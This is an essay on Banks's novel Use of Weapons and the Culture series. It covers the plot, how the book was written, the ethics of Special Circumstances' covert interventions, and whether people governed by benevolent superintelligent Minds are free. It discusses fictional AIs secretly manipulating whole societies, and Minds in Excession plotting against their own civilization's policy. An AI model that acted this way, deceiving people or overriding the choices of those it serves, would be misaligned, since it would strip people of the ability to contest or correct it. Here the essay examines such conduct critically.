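# Iain M. Banks's Use of Weapons and the Rule of Benevolent AI

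## What is the Culture, and what happens in Use of Weapons?

*Use of Weapons* is a science fiction novel by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, published in September 1990. Its central character, Cheradenine Zakalwe, is a mercenary who fights and schemes on other people's planets for the Culture, a rich interstellar society run mostly by machines far cleverer than any human. The machines are also generally kind, and this combination has made the Culture a familiar example in arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), usually as a goal and sometimes as a warning.

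Banks (1954–2013) grew up in Fife and then in Gourock, on the west coast, and studied English, philosophy and psychology at Stirling University. He made his name in 1984 with *The Wasp Factory*, a gruesome novel that was not science fiction, and afterwards roughly alternated between general fiction, signed Iain Banks, and science fiction, signed Iain M. Banks. He said that the general fiction paid for the science fiction. Francis Spufford (2013) recounts in *Iain M Banks’ Universe* that the general fiction sold four or five times as well and that the science fiction was the labour of love.

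Banks's Culture series consists of nine novels and a collection of shorter pieces, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Each book has a mostly new cast and stands on its own. *Use of Weapons* was the third novel published, although Banks drafted it before the others.

### A society run by Minds

Critics have called the Culture both a utopia and an empire. Joseph Norman argues in his doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, that nearly every one-line definition leaves out something crucial. Roughly, the Culture is a civilization of humanoids and intelligent machines that has moved past scarcity. It has no money or formal laws. Its people can change sex, switch off pain and release drugs into their own blood at will, and they commonly live for about four centuries. They number some 30 trillion, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M*.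 In Banks's history, the Culture began thousands of years ago when seven or eight humanoid species, none of them from Earth, joined together.

Most of the Culture's people live on giant ships or on Orbitals, which are rings that spin to imitate gravity. In *Interview with Ken MacLeod about Iain M. Banks*, MacLeod, a science fiction writer and school friend of Banks, told Andrew Liptak how Banks worked out the size of an Orbital. The ring had to give one Earth gravity on its inner surface and turn once every 24 hours, so that its inhabitants would have a normal day. The acceleration at the rim of a spinning ring is 4π²R/T², where R is the radius and T is the time of one turn. For an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared and a turn of 86,400 seconds, R is about 1.85 million kilometres, nearly five times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. No known material could withstand the stress,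 so Banks added force fields.

Each ship and each Orbital has a Mind, a conscious AI that runs it without taking orders from a crew and may have billions of people in its care. Banks told Jude Roberts (2014), who interviewed him for a doctorate on the series, that a ship is roughly like a body to its Mind. The Mind would be helpless without the ship, but the Mind is what matters. AI researchers would call a Mind a *superintelligence*, meaning an intelligence far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI's aims and conduct fit the interests or values of the people it affects, and Banks's stories begin long after somebody has more or less achieved it. The Culture's other machine citizens are drones, which are mobile and usually about as intelligent as a human. They also have humanlike personalities, some of them unpleasant.

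When MacLeod first heard about the Culture, he told Banks that it was communism in Marx's sense, with abundance and no classes, state or money. Banks came to agree, and by 2010 he was describing it to Roberts as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons".

The weapons matter because the Culture doesn't keep to itself. A branch called Contact studies other civilizations and sometimes interferes in them. (In *The State of the Art*, a 1989 novella, a Contact ship finds Earth in the 1970s and decides only to watch.) Contact contains a covert service, Special Circumstances, or SC, which uses methods the Culture's ordinary morals would forbid, including bribery, blackmail, assassination and occasionally war. *Paternalism* means overriding or bypassing people's choices for their own good, and SC practises it on whole planets. Because a utopia produces few soldiers, SC often hires them from elsewhere, and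 Zakalwe is one of them.

### The mission to fetch Beychae

Banks tells the story in two strands that alternate by chapter. The chapters numbered in words (One, Two, Three) move forward through a single mission. The chapters numbered in Roman numerals count down from XIII, each set earlier in Zakalwe's life than the one before.

In the forward chapters, Diziet Sma, a Culture woman who works for SC, is undercover at a peace conference when her companion, a drone named Skaffen-Amtiskaw, interrupts her with news that war is coming in the Voerenhutz star cluster. Tsoldrin Beychae, the former president who might prevent it, has retired to study. SC wants Zakalwe, who helped stabilize the cluster years ago, to persuade him to come out of retirement.

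Zakalwe has deliberately gone missing. SC had set a knife missile, a tiny and lethal surveillance drone, to track him, but he lured it into a medical scanner and burned it out with a hidden laser. The Culture searches hundreds of star systems before Sma finds him on a tropical atoll, where he has already packed his bags and is saying goodbye to a girlfriend. He accepts the job at once, on the condition that the Culture takes him to a woman named Livueta in addition to his usual pay.

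According to SuperSummary's study guide, *Use of Weapons*, Beychae lives in Solotol, a city inside a canyon two kilometres deep. Zakalwe arrives with unlimited money from a Culture front company, buys up businesses and broadcasters, and names them all "Staberinde", so that even a recluse in an underground archive is bound to hear the word. It means something to Beychae and a good deal more to Zakalwe, though readers don't yet know what. The local rulers let Zakalwe see Beychae, who turns out to be more their prisoner than their guest. Beychae's young assistant works for them, and when the escape starts she aims a laser at Beychae instead of Zakalwe. The two men get away, crash at a remote observatory, and pass the time arguing about whether the Culture is as disinterested as its agents claim. Beychae later reaches neutral territory and begins to speak publicly for peace.

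Zakalwe ends up in the war anyway. Soldiers of the Balzeit Hegemonarchy, one of the factions, seize him at the observatory because they take him for a saviour their prophecies promised. Sma tells him to win for them, and he does very well, drawing the enemy into the mountains and cutting their supply lines. Then Sma returns and tells him to lose, because a political deal now requires the other side to win. He gives way but refuses to abandon the Hegemonarchy's people before dawn. He shaves his head and walks into their citadel as the enemy storms it, neither fighting nor hiding. Shot and bleeding, he drags dead soldiers into a pattern on top of the wall as a distress signal that the Culture can see from above.

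### The chapters that run backward

The Roman-numeral chapters begin with the more recent jobs. Zakalwe kills the Ethnarch Kerian, a genocidal dictator who broke a bargain with the Culture. He sits out a siege at a Winter Palace with a young princess whose world is ending. He falls in love with a poet, Shias Engin, who traces the scars on his body and feels him flinch when she finds a small puckered one near his heart. On the planet Fohls, the natives cut off his head, and the Culture recovers him barely alive. Dying in a volcanic crater, he scratches a distress signal in bird droppings, which he later repeats on the citadel wall. He tries to be a poet and fails. Further back, he spends decades on a slow ship under a false name, thinking about suicide.

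He is also afraid of chairs. In one chapter he ties a captured enemy to a chair, and he is plainly thinking of another chair. Abigail Nussbaum (2006), in the review *Use of Weapons by Iain M. Banks*, describes him as brilliant, restless and driven by guilt over some great failure he can't escape.

The countdown ends with the failure. Cheradenine Zakalwe grows up in a great house with his sisters, Darckense and Livueta, and a boy named Elethiomel. As adults, the two men command opposite sides in a civil war. Elethiomel holds Darckense hostage aboard the *Staberinde*, a battleship he has cemented into a dry dock and turned into a fortress. Zakalwe besieges the ship but will not attack it while his sister is inside. Elethiomel then murders Darckense, makes a small white chair from her bones, covers its cushion with her skin, and sends it to Zakalwe. When it arrives, Zakalwe shoots himself in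 the head.

The chair made from Darckense's body is used as a weapon, though the horror of it makes its military purpose easy to miss. Nussbaum took it for a provocation, meant to draw a rash assault on the ship. A reader replied under the review that Elethiomel's troops break out on the day the chair arrives, while the opposing general is in no state to command, and Nussbaum accepted the correction.

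### Who Zakalwe is

Back in the forward strand, the wounded man refuses treatment until the Culture takes him to Livueta. On his home planet, the *Staberinde* now stands in a public park as a museum piece. Livueta, old and white-haired, works as a nurse in a hospital city and will not speak to him. While he weeps, she tells Sma that her brother Cheradenine died nearly two hundred years ago, after the chair came. The man the Culture has employed all this time is Elethiomel, who took his victim's name.

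Elethiomel collapses with a brain aneurysm, and Skaffen-Amtiskaw operates on the spot. The novel doesn't say outright whether he lives, but the prologue and epilogue show that he survives and goes back to war. In them, a young man and a drunken old field marshal have planted a nuclear bomb in an abandoned city and sit up to watch the flash. The young man keeps running a hand over his bare scalp as if he still had long hair. This detail places the scene after the night in the citadel, an order Banks later confirmed.

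The deception fools the machines as well as the reader. In the blurb on *USE OF WEAPONS was published in 1990*, the novel's page on the official Banks website, the drone dismisses the man as a burnt-out case, but "not even its machine intelligence could see the horrors ..."

### Why readers trust him first

Banks doesn't reveal the murder until late in the book. By then, readers have seen the man beheaded, and watched him lose his lover and stay with doomed people when he could have left, so they already feel sorry for him. If the story were told chronologically, it would open with the murder. Readers would then see the love affair, the bad poems and the wars as the later life of a murderer, and few would have much sympathy for him.

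The trick depends on both strands having a character named Zakalwe. The strands seem to join at the pistol shot, which seems to be the source of the wound the older man has been carrying, so readers naturally infer that he survived. The phrase "they almost won", as the reader who corrected Nussbaum remembered it, encourages this inference because it could describe either the doctors at the bedside or Elethiomel's troops at the breakout. Boris Smus, writing on a personal blog, found the interleaved format artificial until the revelation but necessary in hindsight, because Banks needed readers on Zakalwe's side before he overturned the story. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism III* points out that Banks's earlier novel *The Wasp Factory* has the same basic narrative structure, but without backward-running chapter numbers to draw attention to it.

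Nussbaum thinks the novel loses too much through its twist. Banks shows the crime and, long afterwards, the guilt, but never the moment when a man capable of making that chair came to see it as unforgivable. Without that moment, the man who committed the crime and the man who repents aren't believable as the same person. Nussbaum also complains that the revelation replaces the question of whether the Culture has the right to act with the question of whether Elethiomel can ever be good. He needs the Culture to be right so badly that he can't judge it.

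The same reader admitted that the surprise hides much of Elethiomel's inner life, but argued that the story makes no sense without the surprise. The best commanders use people coldly, as weapons. The real Zakalwe could not do this or even understand it, while Elethiomel can and wishes he couldn't, which may be why he took Zakalwe's name.

The missing scene seems a real loss, though it is hard to see how Banks could have included it without revealing the twist. The complaint about swapped problems is weaker. A general who won't storm a ship because his sister is aboard is a better man than Elethiomel, but he would have been much less useful to SC. Readers therefore learn something from the twist about SC as well as about the man it employs.

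### From the 1974 draft to the 1990 book

Banks wrote the first draft in 1974, when he was 20, he told Publishers Weekly (*The Broadest of Canvases*, 2012). He invented Zakalwe before the Culture. He wanted a deeply flawed man, a paid killer, who was nonetheless fighting for the good side, so he had to work out what the good side was. He told Roberts that the Culture was at first a "single-use solution", a society that deserved Zakalwe's help and was unsentimental enough to hire him. The Culture was also a reply to the science fiction he had been reading, because he found British science fiction gloomy and American science fiction too right-wing. He was responding above all to space opera, the branch of the genre with starships, galactic empires and big wars. MacLeod remembers Banks's running joke that he meant to capture space opera's moral high ground for the Left.

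"Even I couldn't read it," Banks said of the draft in *In conversation with Andrew J Wilson* (1995). It had sixty-four chapters, with two things going on in each, and a lot of purple prose. Its structure required the emotional climax to fall exactly in the middle, so the second half was an anticlimax. Publishers turned it down, along with early versions of *Against a Dark Background*, *The State of the Art* and *The Player of Games*. Banks wrote *The Wasp Factory* partly because far more publishers would look at a novel that wasn't science fiction.

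In the interview *In conversation with Michael Cobley* (1990), Banks mentions two old, unpublished science fiction drafts. He says their stories were fine but the writing was terrible, and that he means to rewrite them. He doesn't name them, but by the chronology he gave Wilson they can only be *Use of Weapons* and *Against a Dark Background*.

Banks had declared the book unsaveable, but MacLeod thought there was a good novel in it and proposed reordering the material. One strand now runs backward, so the earliest and latest events come together in the closing pages and the climax falls at the end. In the published book's acknowledgement, Banks thanks MacLeod for arguing "the old warrior out of retirement", which is also what Sma does in the opening chapters. Banks went on crediting him for decades, and told SFX's *Iain M Banks Interview* that the book would probably never have appeared if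 MacLeod hadn't stayed interested in it for years after reading that first draft. The rewrite kept some of the elaborate structure. On the official site, Banks describes the whole book as concentric, like rings of defences around a castle or ripples around a stone in a pond.

The novel was shortlisted for the 1991 Arthur C. Clarke Award and won Germany's Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis for foreign fiction in 1993 (the date given by both the official site's *Awards & Adaptations* and SFADB's *Iain M Banks Chronology*). Banks told Wilson that he ranked it second among all his books, behind *The Bridge*, and MacLeod says it was always his favourite of the Culture novels. SF Encyclopedia reports that it is generally considered one of the best in the series. Nussbaum objects to the ending but calls the novel very good and recommends it. The novelist Carrie Vaughn (2017) writes in *Iain M Banks Use of Weapons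 and an Extreme Sense of Wonder* that she admired the double timeline and borrowed a simplified form of it for a book of her own, though she admits feeling that she had cheated a little.

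## How do the Minds use Zakalwe, and are their interventions justified?

In *Use of Weapons*, orders start with Minds that readers barely meet. They foresee a war in the Voerenhutz cluster and decide that Beychae might stop it and that Zakalwe should fetch him. The drone Skaffen-Amtiskaw, which once saved Sma's life by massacring a band of attackers, brings her the decision and guards her while she acts on it. Sma knows the aim but can't change it, though she can choose how to approach Zakalwe and what to promise him. Zakalwe knows whom to fetch and roughly why, and he picks the methods, such as filling Solotol with businesses called Staberinde. Beychae learns of the plan when Zakalwe arrives. The people of the cluster, whose war it would be, don't know about the plan and have no say in it.

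The campaign for the Balzeit Hegemonarchy strains this arrangement further. A fan's blog post, *Winning A War* (2014), describes how Zakalwe fights with a losing army. He gives up a province containing a dozen holy sites, because defending it would wreck them and a victorious army will get them back intact. The enemy's commanders will see the trap, but their superiors will order them in anyway. He stops bombing the roads so that refugees will clog them, and he bombs a few bridges and oil refineries to make the enemy cautious about fuel, even if they have enough. He also proposes dropping a defunct spacecraft on the Imperial Court while it meets with its generals, and passing it off as the first of a new series of missiles. He would then negotiate with the commoners' parliament during the civil war that follows.

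The plan is clever, but it uses refugees to obstruct the enemy. Zakalwe uses people much as SC uses him. Then Sma tells him that his side has to lose. He had thought the job was to win, but for the Minds victory was one possible means to a settlement elsewhere. The soldiers who trusted him die for a deal they never heard of. Nussbaum describes the same long view in *Use of Weapons by Iain M. Banks*: millions may die under a dictator whom the Culture installed because he was the lesser of two evils and might eventually leave his planet closer to a just society.

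Zakalwe has also tried this work on his own. While SC had lost track of him, he offered ageing rulers longer lives if they would govern less cruelly, and the scheme left a good deal of conflict behind. He had copied the bribe, the part of SC's method he could see, but he had no Minds to tell him what the rulers' rivals would do next.

### Does he consent?

In one sense, Zakalwe plainly consents to work for Special Circumstances (SC). In return, SC gives him money and restores his youth, and he bargains for the meeting with Livueta as well. He can also leave, and has already done so when the novel opens. He left after destroying the knife missile that SC had set to follow him without his agreement, and he seems to have been managing well on his atoll.

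But agreeing to work for SC is different from agreeing to everything SC does with Zakalwe. He takes the Balzeit job believing he is meant to win, and learns the real terms only after he has committed an army to it. His need for forgiveness also weakens his bargaining position, because only the Culture is offering to take him to Livueta. He arguably consents to working for SC but not to many of the ways it uses him. He also deceives SC, which hired him without knowing that he was Elethiomel.

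Banks never settles whether anyone in SC knows that it has hired Elethiomel. Sma and the drone Skaffen-Amtiskaw don't know, but a drone is far below a Mind. A contributor to the forum thread *Question about Cheradenine Zakalwe (Spoilers! Read Use of Weapons First!)* thinks the ship Minds knew, partly because they found Livueta so easily. This is a reasonable guess, since the *Staberinde* is a museum piece on a planet the Culture can visit, its name was all over Solotol, and a Mind that could trace Livueta could presumably have found out that her brother was dead. But the Culture has a strong taboo against reading people's minds (in *Excession*, a later novel, other ships shun one that does it), so the Minds may simply have believed him.

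Whether or not the Minds knew who Zakalwe really was, the answer is awkward for SC. If they didn't know, they plan the futures of whole planets but failed to check the identity of a man they employed for decades. If they did, they let Sma work beside him without telling her, and they judged a man who could make that chair to be suitable for the job.

### The case for interfering

Banks himself had few doubts. The Culture's rule, he said in a 2010 interview with David Smith that Norman quotes, is "when in doubt, intervene", and it "can prove statistically that interfering is the right thing". Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

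1. The Minds foresee the results of interfering better than the people who live there.
2. Their interference reduces suffering on average.
3. Anyone who can prevent great suffering ought to do so.
4. SC may therefore use secret and violent means.

The hardest case for the claim about foresight is the failed intervention behind *Look to Windward* (2000), a later Culture novel set in its aftermath. The Chelgrians, a species of large catlike aliens, had lived under a caste system for thousands of years. *Caste War*, a Fandom wiki entry that cites the novel's chapters, reconstructs the Culture's intervention. The Culture secretly promised technological help in exchange for parliamentary support for the Equalitarian movement. An Equalitarian named Kapyre became president and freed the lower castes. After a failed revolt by the Guards, the next government brought more lower-caste Chelgrians into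 the armed forces and set up new militias. The Culture expected no more serious trouble and began withdrawing its people. Then Kapyre's successor, Muonze, turned the newly armed castes on their former masters.

The war lasted less than 50 days and killed about 4.5 billion Chelgrians. The entry cites the novel's fourteenth chapter for the death toll, and Andy Johnson gives the same figure on his podcast about classic science fiction. Nussbaum's review, *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), and Publishers Weekly's *Look to windward* both give five billion, probably rounded up.

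The Minds underestimated how badly lower-caste Chelgrians wanted revenge. Even the upper castes, who lived alongside them, did not see the attack coming, so the Minds may well have foreseen more than the locals did. But anyone proposing to rearrange a civilization should meet a higher standard. The Minds' confidence also made the disaster worse, because it had led them to withdraw early. As the war spread, the Culture lost touch with 90% of its Chelgrian contacts, who were dead, captive or in hiding.

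### Averages and rare disasters

Banks gives no record of SC's successes and failures, so the figures here are invented. Suppose SC intervenes 100 times. Ninety interventions save a million lives each, and the other ten go wrong and cause five million deaths each. SC then saves a net 40 million lives (90 million minus 50 million), or an average of 400,000 per intervention. Most people would call this a good record, despite the ten failures.

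One failure on roughly the Chelgrian scale, killing five billion people, would cancel 5,000 successes that each saved a million lives. Ordinary interventions also include failures, so they save an average of 400,000 lives each, and SC would need about 12,500 of them to make up the loss. The policy therefore saves lives on average only if the chance of such a disaster is below about 1 in 12,500 per intervention.

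A good record can't easily show that the chance is so low. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, disasters would take an expected five million lives per intervention, far more than the 400,000 it gains. Yet SC would still have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 interventions without a disaster, and its statisticians could then honestly report that interfering works.

This doesn't defeat the case for intervention, because doing nothing can also end in rare disasters. The war that Beychae might prevent could spread across a whole cluster, and a caste system that lasts for millennia ruins a great many lives, even if there is no single figure to compare with the 4.5 billion. The novels also aren't a fair sample. Banks had to write about interventions that went wrong in interesting ways, because a planet that quietly improved would probably not have made a publishable story.

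To show statistically that their interventions do good, the Minds would need to compare worlds they changed with similar worlds they left alone. They do seem to want such a comparison, since in *The State of the Art* Contact leaves Earth alone partly so that it can serve as a control. This makes Banks's talk of statistical proof more credible, though it doesn't help the people in the control group.

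### Duty, and what it permits

Most readers will grant the part of the argument that says the Culture has a duty to help. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath contrasts the Culture with the Federation in *Star Trek*, whose Prime Directive forbids interference in less advanced societies. He points out that people enjoy debating whether they would kill Hitler as a baby, and that the Culture really faces choices of this kind. Standing by while a fascist dictatorship crushes a democracy seems wrong if one could easily stop it.

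The trouble is that the Culture also needs people it can help. Banks said in the same 2010 interview that its citizens have nothing left to strive for personally, so they look out at the galaxy's wars and diseases and decide to do something, which makes them "feel good about themselves". They can enjoy helping and still do it well. But if they would be miserable without anyone to help, they may see a need for intervention where there is none, and nobody outside the Culture is in a position to check their judgment.

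Banks was much harder on real governments. His friend Ken MacLeod recalled, as Norman reports, that Banks opposed every war the British state fought in his lifetime except NATO's over Kosovo. These views do not necessarily conflict, since someone can believe that well-informed, disinterested outsiders should intervene and that British governments are neither well informed nor disinterested. But Banks's defence of SC then depends heavily on how well the Minds judge and how little they want for themselves.

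Even if the duty is real, it doesn't follow that SC may lie and kill to fulfil it. Sma argues that her branch deals in the "moral equivalent of black holes", places where the ordinary rules of right and wrong break down. Philosophers call a less dramatic version the problem of dirty hands, in which a politician must do something wrong to bring about something good. One response is threshold deontology, the view that prohibitions on acts like murder hold until the stakes pass some very high level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* suggests that much talk of dirty hands involves rejecting absolute prohibitions while keeping "a certain wistful attachment to their flavour".

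Sma's speech somewhat resembles a threshold view, which could excuse an assassination that stops a genocide. A permanent department with its own ships and mercenaries on call is harder to excuse on those grounds. Heath reads the name Special Circumstances as a promise that no dirty act sets a precedent, but by Zakalwe's time SC has been treating its acts as exceptions for a very long time. Sma's comparison to a black hole is also unfortunate, since nobody outside one can see what happens inside.

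Secrecy probably weakens the case for SC more than violence does. People who don't know that someone is steering their politics can't object or point out a mistake. In the Chelgrian war, the Culture finally contacted both sides and confessed how far it had meddled. The two sides began negotiating and soon made peace. The confession came after billions had died, and it may have worked because it gave them a common enemy, but it achieved what the secret programme had not. The Culture then apologized and promised reparations, which didn't satisfy everyone on Chel. By ancient custom, the war dead could enter heaven only if an equal number of the enemy died, so a group of Chelgrians sent an agent to kill that many people on a Culture Orbital.

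### Spreading the Culture

Another problem is what SC counts as an improvement. At the observatory, Beychae warns Zakalwe that the Culture wants others to resemble it and believes "every civilization should be run by its machines", which he says fewer people want.

Heath builds a theory on this suspicion. He argues that cultures used to spread largely because they supported institutions that worked, as Rome's did. Once technology has solved the problems of scarcity and order, every culture can support a comfortable society, and a culture's success depends on how good it is at spreading. The Culture attracts people with drugs, sex and endless games. Its citizens live pleasant lives of hobbies, but little depends on what they do. Contact meets their need for something that matters by giving them good works to do, and these turn other societies into something like the Culture. The citizens see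 this as helping the "good guys" win. Heath says that, seen from outside, the Culture is reproducing itself and has no other purpose, rather like the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet.

His best example is the status of machines. SC works against "carbon fascists", people who believe that only human experience has any value in itself. Most readers of the novels would side with SC here, but a civilization run by machines isn't neutral when it decides for others how much machines matter.

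A commenter on the essay replied that on this account every society is the Borg, since all of them try to pass on their values. That seems right, if incomplete. Campaigners against slavery also wanted other countries to become more like their own in one respect, and that doesn't count against them. Heath's claim that the Culture has no other purpose is too strong, since some of the plots don't fit it. Norman points out that after the Idirans, a religious warrior empire, lost a war with the Culture, only a few of the survivors joined it, while many went into exile or set up independent habitats. In *The Hydrogen Sonata*, Culture ships establish that the holy book of a people called the Gzilt is a fraud but decide not to tell them, and the Gzilt go ahead with their plan to leave the physical universe.

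Still, Norman also mentions that the Idirans' computer network became a Culture Mind in all but name. Beychae would have noticed that.

Other critics use the language of empire. Sherryl Vint, in Norman's account, finds a tension in the series between "benevolent imperialism" and the discontent it produces. Patricia Kerslake calls the Culture a "meta-empire" that wins by being so attractive that its rivals give up their own identities to join. Chris Brown, a scholar of international relations, made a more generous comparison in a 2001 article for the journal *Millennium*, "'Special Circumstances': Intervention by a Liberal Utopia". He saw similarities between SC's missions and Western military interventions, but took the Culture to be Banks's idea of what the West might become without scarcity. In a drier later review, *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), he writes that the Culture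 "is pretty sure it knows best".

Banks thought it pointless to call the Culture an empire, because empires conquer and exploit, while the Culture takes neither land nor tribute. Norman agrees, adding that the Culture has no ruling centre and mainly tries to suppress things like slavery and genocide. On the usual meaning of the word, they have the stronger argument. But someone can dominate people without taking anything from them. The Hegemonarchy's soldiers had no way to refuse the Minds' decision or even to hear about it, and the Culture's lack of interest in their resources would have made little difference to them.

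### Why use a human at all?

Zakalwe reflects that the Culture's machines do everything except feel pleasure better than its people do. When SC pulls Sma out of her peace conference, it leaves a machine double in her place, so it could presumably have built a machine version of Zakalwe too.

The novel suggests some reasons for the Minds to use Zakalwe. Beychae, a retired statesman, knows him from their earlier work in the cluster and may trust his judgement when he wouldn't trust a stranger's. Zakalwe can also pass among humanoids without revealing who sent him, which a warship overhead could not do. And Culture citizens make reluctant soldiers ("Utopia spawns few warriors", as the novel's opening poem puts it), so hiring an outsider lets them feel useful and keep their distance. None of this quite explains why a Mind couldn't run a convincing copy of him, except that the Culture seems to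 prefer persuading people through other people when it can.

The more complete explanation is that Banks was writing a novel. He created Zakalwe before the Culture, and the all-powerful employer he then invented made plotting harder. Brown complains that in the books about intervention, the Minds are effectively omnipotent compared with the "primitives" they deal with and the agents are practically invulnerable, which rules out too many possibilities. Zakalwe's beheading shows one way round this, since he can at least be badly hurt before the Culture arrives. Brown's favourite in the series is *Excession*, where the Minds are the main characters and face something their power can't deal with.

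## Are the Culture's own people free under the Minds?

Culture citizens can vote on almost anything at home, although the people SC manipulates abroad get no vote on what happens to them. Banks describes the system most fully in his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*. Anyone may call a ballot on any issue at any time, and each citizen has one vote. Everyone affected by a local issue, human or machine, can vote on it. People debate the issue on a public network, and then the Hub, the AI at the centre of an Orbital, usually carries out the decision and monitors the results. Humans take turns helping, more as liaison officers than as decision-makers. One of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more someone wants power, the less of it they should get.

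The Culture has manners instead of laws. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties and find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the network. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. People who are violent but haven't killed anyone get milder versions. This is gentle by the standards of any real state, but a slap-drone is still a guard whom the prisoner can't dismiss, so Banks's claim that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory" can't be quite true.

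Votes count for less aboard a ship, because the ship is a Mind's body. Banks says "even the most arrogant craft at least pretend to listen" when their guests ask for more parkland or a detour to watch a supernova. The ships don't need anyone aboard, and he describes the status of their humans and drones as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

This seems to conflict with Banks's views on economics. He prefers planning to markets, but thinks real planned economies always lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens in setting the goals. Participation on an Orbital sounds continual and intimate enough, but whether it is decisive depends on what a Hub would do if it lost a vote on something it cared about. Banks gives no example of this happening.

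Banks's explanation of how the Culture became free has a similar gap. He argues that an army can surround rebels on a planet, but a self-sufficient ship or habitat in space is hard to control without destroying it. States and corporations therefore lose control, and the result is "socialism within, anarchy without". This doesn't explain how passengers could defy the ship itself.

### Where the Minds' kindness comes from

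Banks thought real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with humans. He also thought they might agree to further the aims of the civilization that made them, and that good software design could make this more likely. AIs have designed the Culture's new AIs, within broad limits, for nearly all of its history. A new AI must want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and it must find its own thinking rewarding.

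Kindness to humans isn't on the list, but Banks argues for it indirectly. He says a mind that delights in finding things out would want a varied universe, and would think it mad and boring to fill the galaxy with copies of itself. The Culture also gives its AIs little reason to rebel, because it leaves the drudgery to machines too simple to be conscious. A few AIs still turn out with personality problems, and Banks says they can choose a redesign in which they cooperate, a more limited role, or a constrained form of exile.

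As an answer to the alignment problem, this deals with resentment, includes a procedure for mistakes, and has one superintelligence check another's work. But it doesn't explain how anyone built the first AIs that were trustworthy enough to design the rest. Banks simply says that the Culture's AIs cooperate with its humans. Curiosity is also a weak basis for kindness, since a mind could find people interesting the way a biologist finds mice interesting. And the options for faulty AIs only help if somebody notices the fault and the AI accepts one of them. In *Excession*, a group of Minds plots against the Culture's own policy. David Horwich, in an essay for Strange Horizons, notes that the plot fails but nearly leads to disaster.

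Banks wasn't really trying to solve the problem. He told Roberts that debates about the nature of future AIs were "jumping the gun", though he hoped that humans might invent some that were "smarter and more decent than we are". But in an interview with The Courier, he compared the Minds to Greek gods, powerful and capricious, who enjoy playing with human lives.

### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, they might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that becoming pets would be a disaster however kind our owners were. The argument closely fits the Culture, though Sparrow doesn't discuss it.

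It draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people judge them. They are dominated even if the holder never uses the power, because their freedom depends on the holder's goodwill. A democratic government can avoid dominating its citizens because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

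The Minds can interfere in people's lives, since they run the air supply. Ballots let people contest what the Minds do, so the Minds' power isn't wholly arbitrary. But machines usually carry out the results, and it is hard to see how anyone could overthrow a Hub, so by Pettit's standard the Culture's people are probably not free. On the more familiar view, that people are free if nobody actually stops them from doing what they want, they are freer than anyone who has ever lived. Banks seems to have had the familiar view in mind. He told Roberts that the Culture's technology is "absolutely at the command of the humans", but he was talking about unthinking technology, such as factories, and not about the Minds, which people can only ask to do things.

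Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and asks whether this would be so bad. Luck argues that anyone who thinks so should also hope that God doesn't exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. Luck imagines a future humanity, spoiled by luxury, that decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could never act against human interests would allow the attack, so it seems better to have one that could act against them and would stop it. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is the most we can have while something can still stop us for the right reasons.

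The example shows that domination can be worth accepting, but the people in it are still less free, as Luck admits. It also doesn't explain how anyone could tell beforehand that an AI would interfere only for the right reasons, and Luck isn't confident that a real one would. Readers know that the Minds are mostly kind because Banks wrote them that way, but the citizens can judge them only by their record, which has flaws. In *Excession*, other ships shun the mind-reader, but some readers have noticed that none of them stops it.

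### Who gets to be the main character

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, makes a different complaint in *Amputation of Destiny*. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in Narnia who does nearly all the work of defeating the White Witch, although four children are supposed to do it. He expects that people would prefer to have the same health, wealth and opportunities without any Minds around, because they would then be the main characters in their own story.

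Yudkowsky also criticizes Banks's idea in *Consider Phlebas* that Contact's good works justify everyone else's easy life. Rescuing people can't give life a lasting meaning, because it ends when nobody is left to rescue. A Mind could also do it better and faster, which leaves the human helpers with made-up roles. (The machine double that replaces Sma at her peace conference lends some support to this.) Yudkowsky says that either life in the Culture is good enough to justify itself or it needs to change.

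He is right about the good works, but a defender of the Culture can reply that life there is good enough. Friendship and music don't need a war on another planet to justify them. When Roberts asked about creativity, Banks said that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, knowing that "almost any Mind could do it better". People still play chess, decades after a computer beat the world champion. Yudkowsky would answer that chess is only a game, and that nothing in a life made up entirely of games has lasting consequences.

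Alan Jacobs gives evidence on both sides in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009). In *Look to Windward*, the people of an Orbital can experience a concert perfectly in simulation, yet they want real seats so badly that they more or less reinvent money, trading dinner invitations with people they can't stand and even agreeing to go camping. In *The Player of Games*, the champion player Jernau Gurgeh cheats to avoid losing to an adolescent girl, and he pines for a woman who doesn't want him. So people in the Culture can still win and lose things that no Mind can simply give them. Gurgeh himself, though, is on Yudkowsky's side. He complains that "the individual is obsolete" and leaves for five years to play for real stakes in an alien empire, where he has been serving the Minds' own ends all along.

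Yudkowsky would rather have humans grow gradually into Minds themselves. He would also make the first superintelligence nonconscious, so that nobody creates new main characters before humans have decided whether they want any. A commenter under the essay objected that among billions of people, somebody will want to grow much faster than the rest, and the first to become a Mind could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Holding that person back would take an enforcer a lot like a Mind.

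Another commenter pointed out that the novels include a few humans whose judgement the Minds respect. GamesRadar's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two* calls them Referers and describes them as so intuitive that their predictions can sometimes surpass a Mind's. But they are only a handful among 30 trillion people, and the rest still don't have much to do.

### How far the Minds shape people

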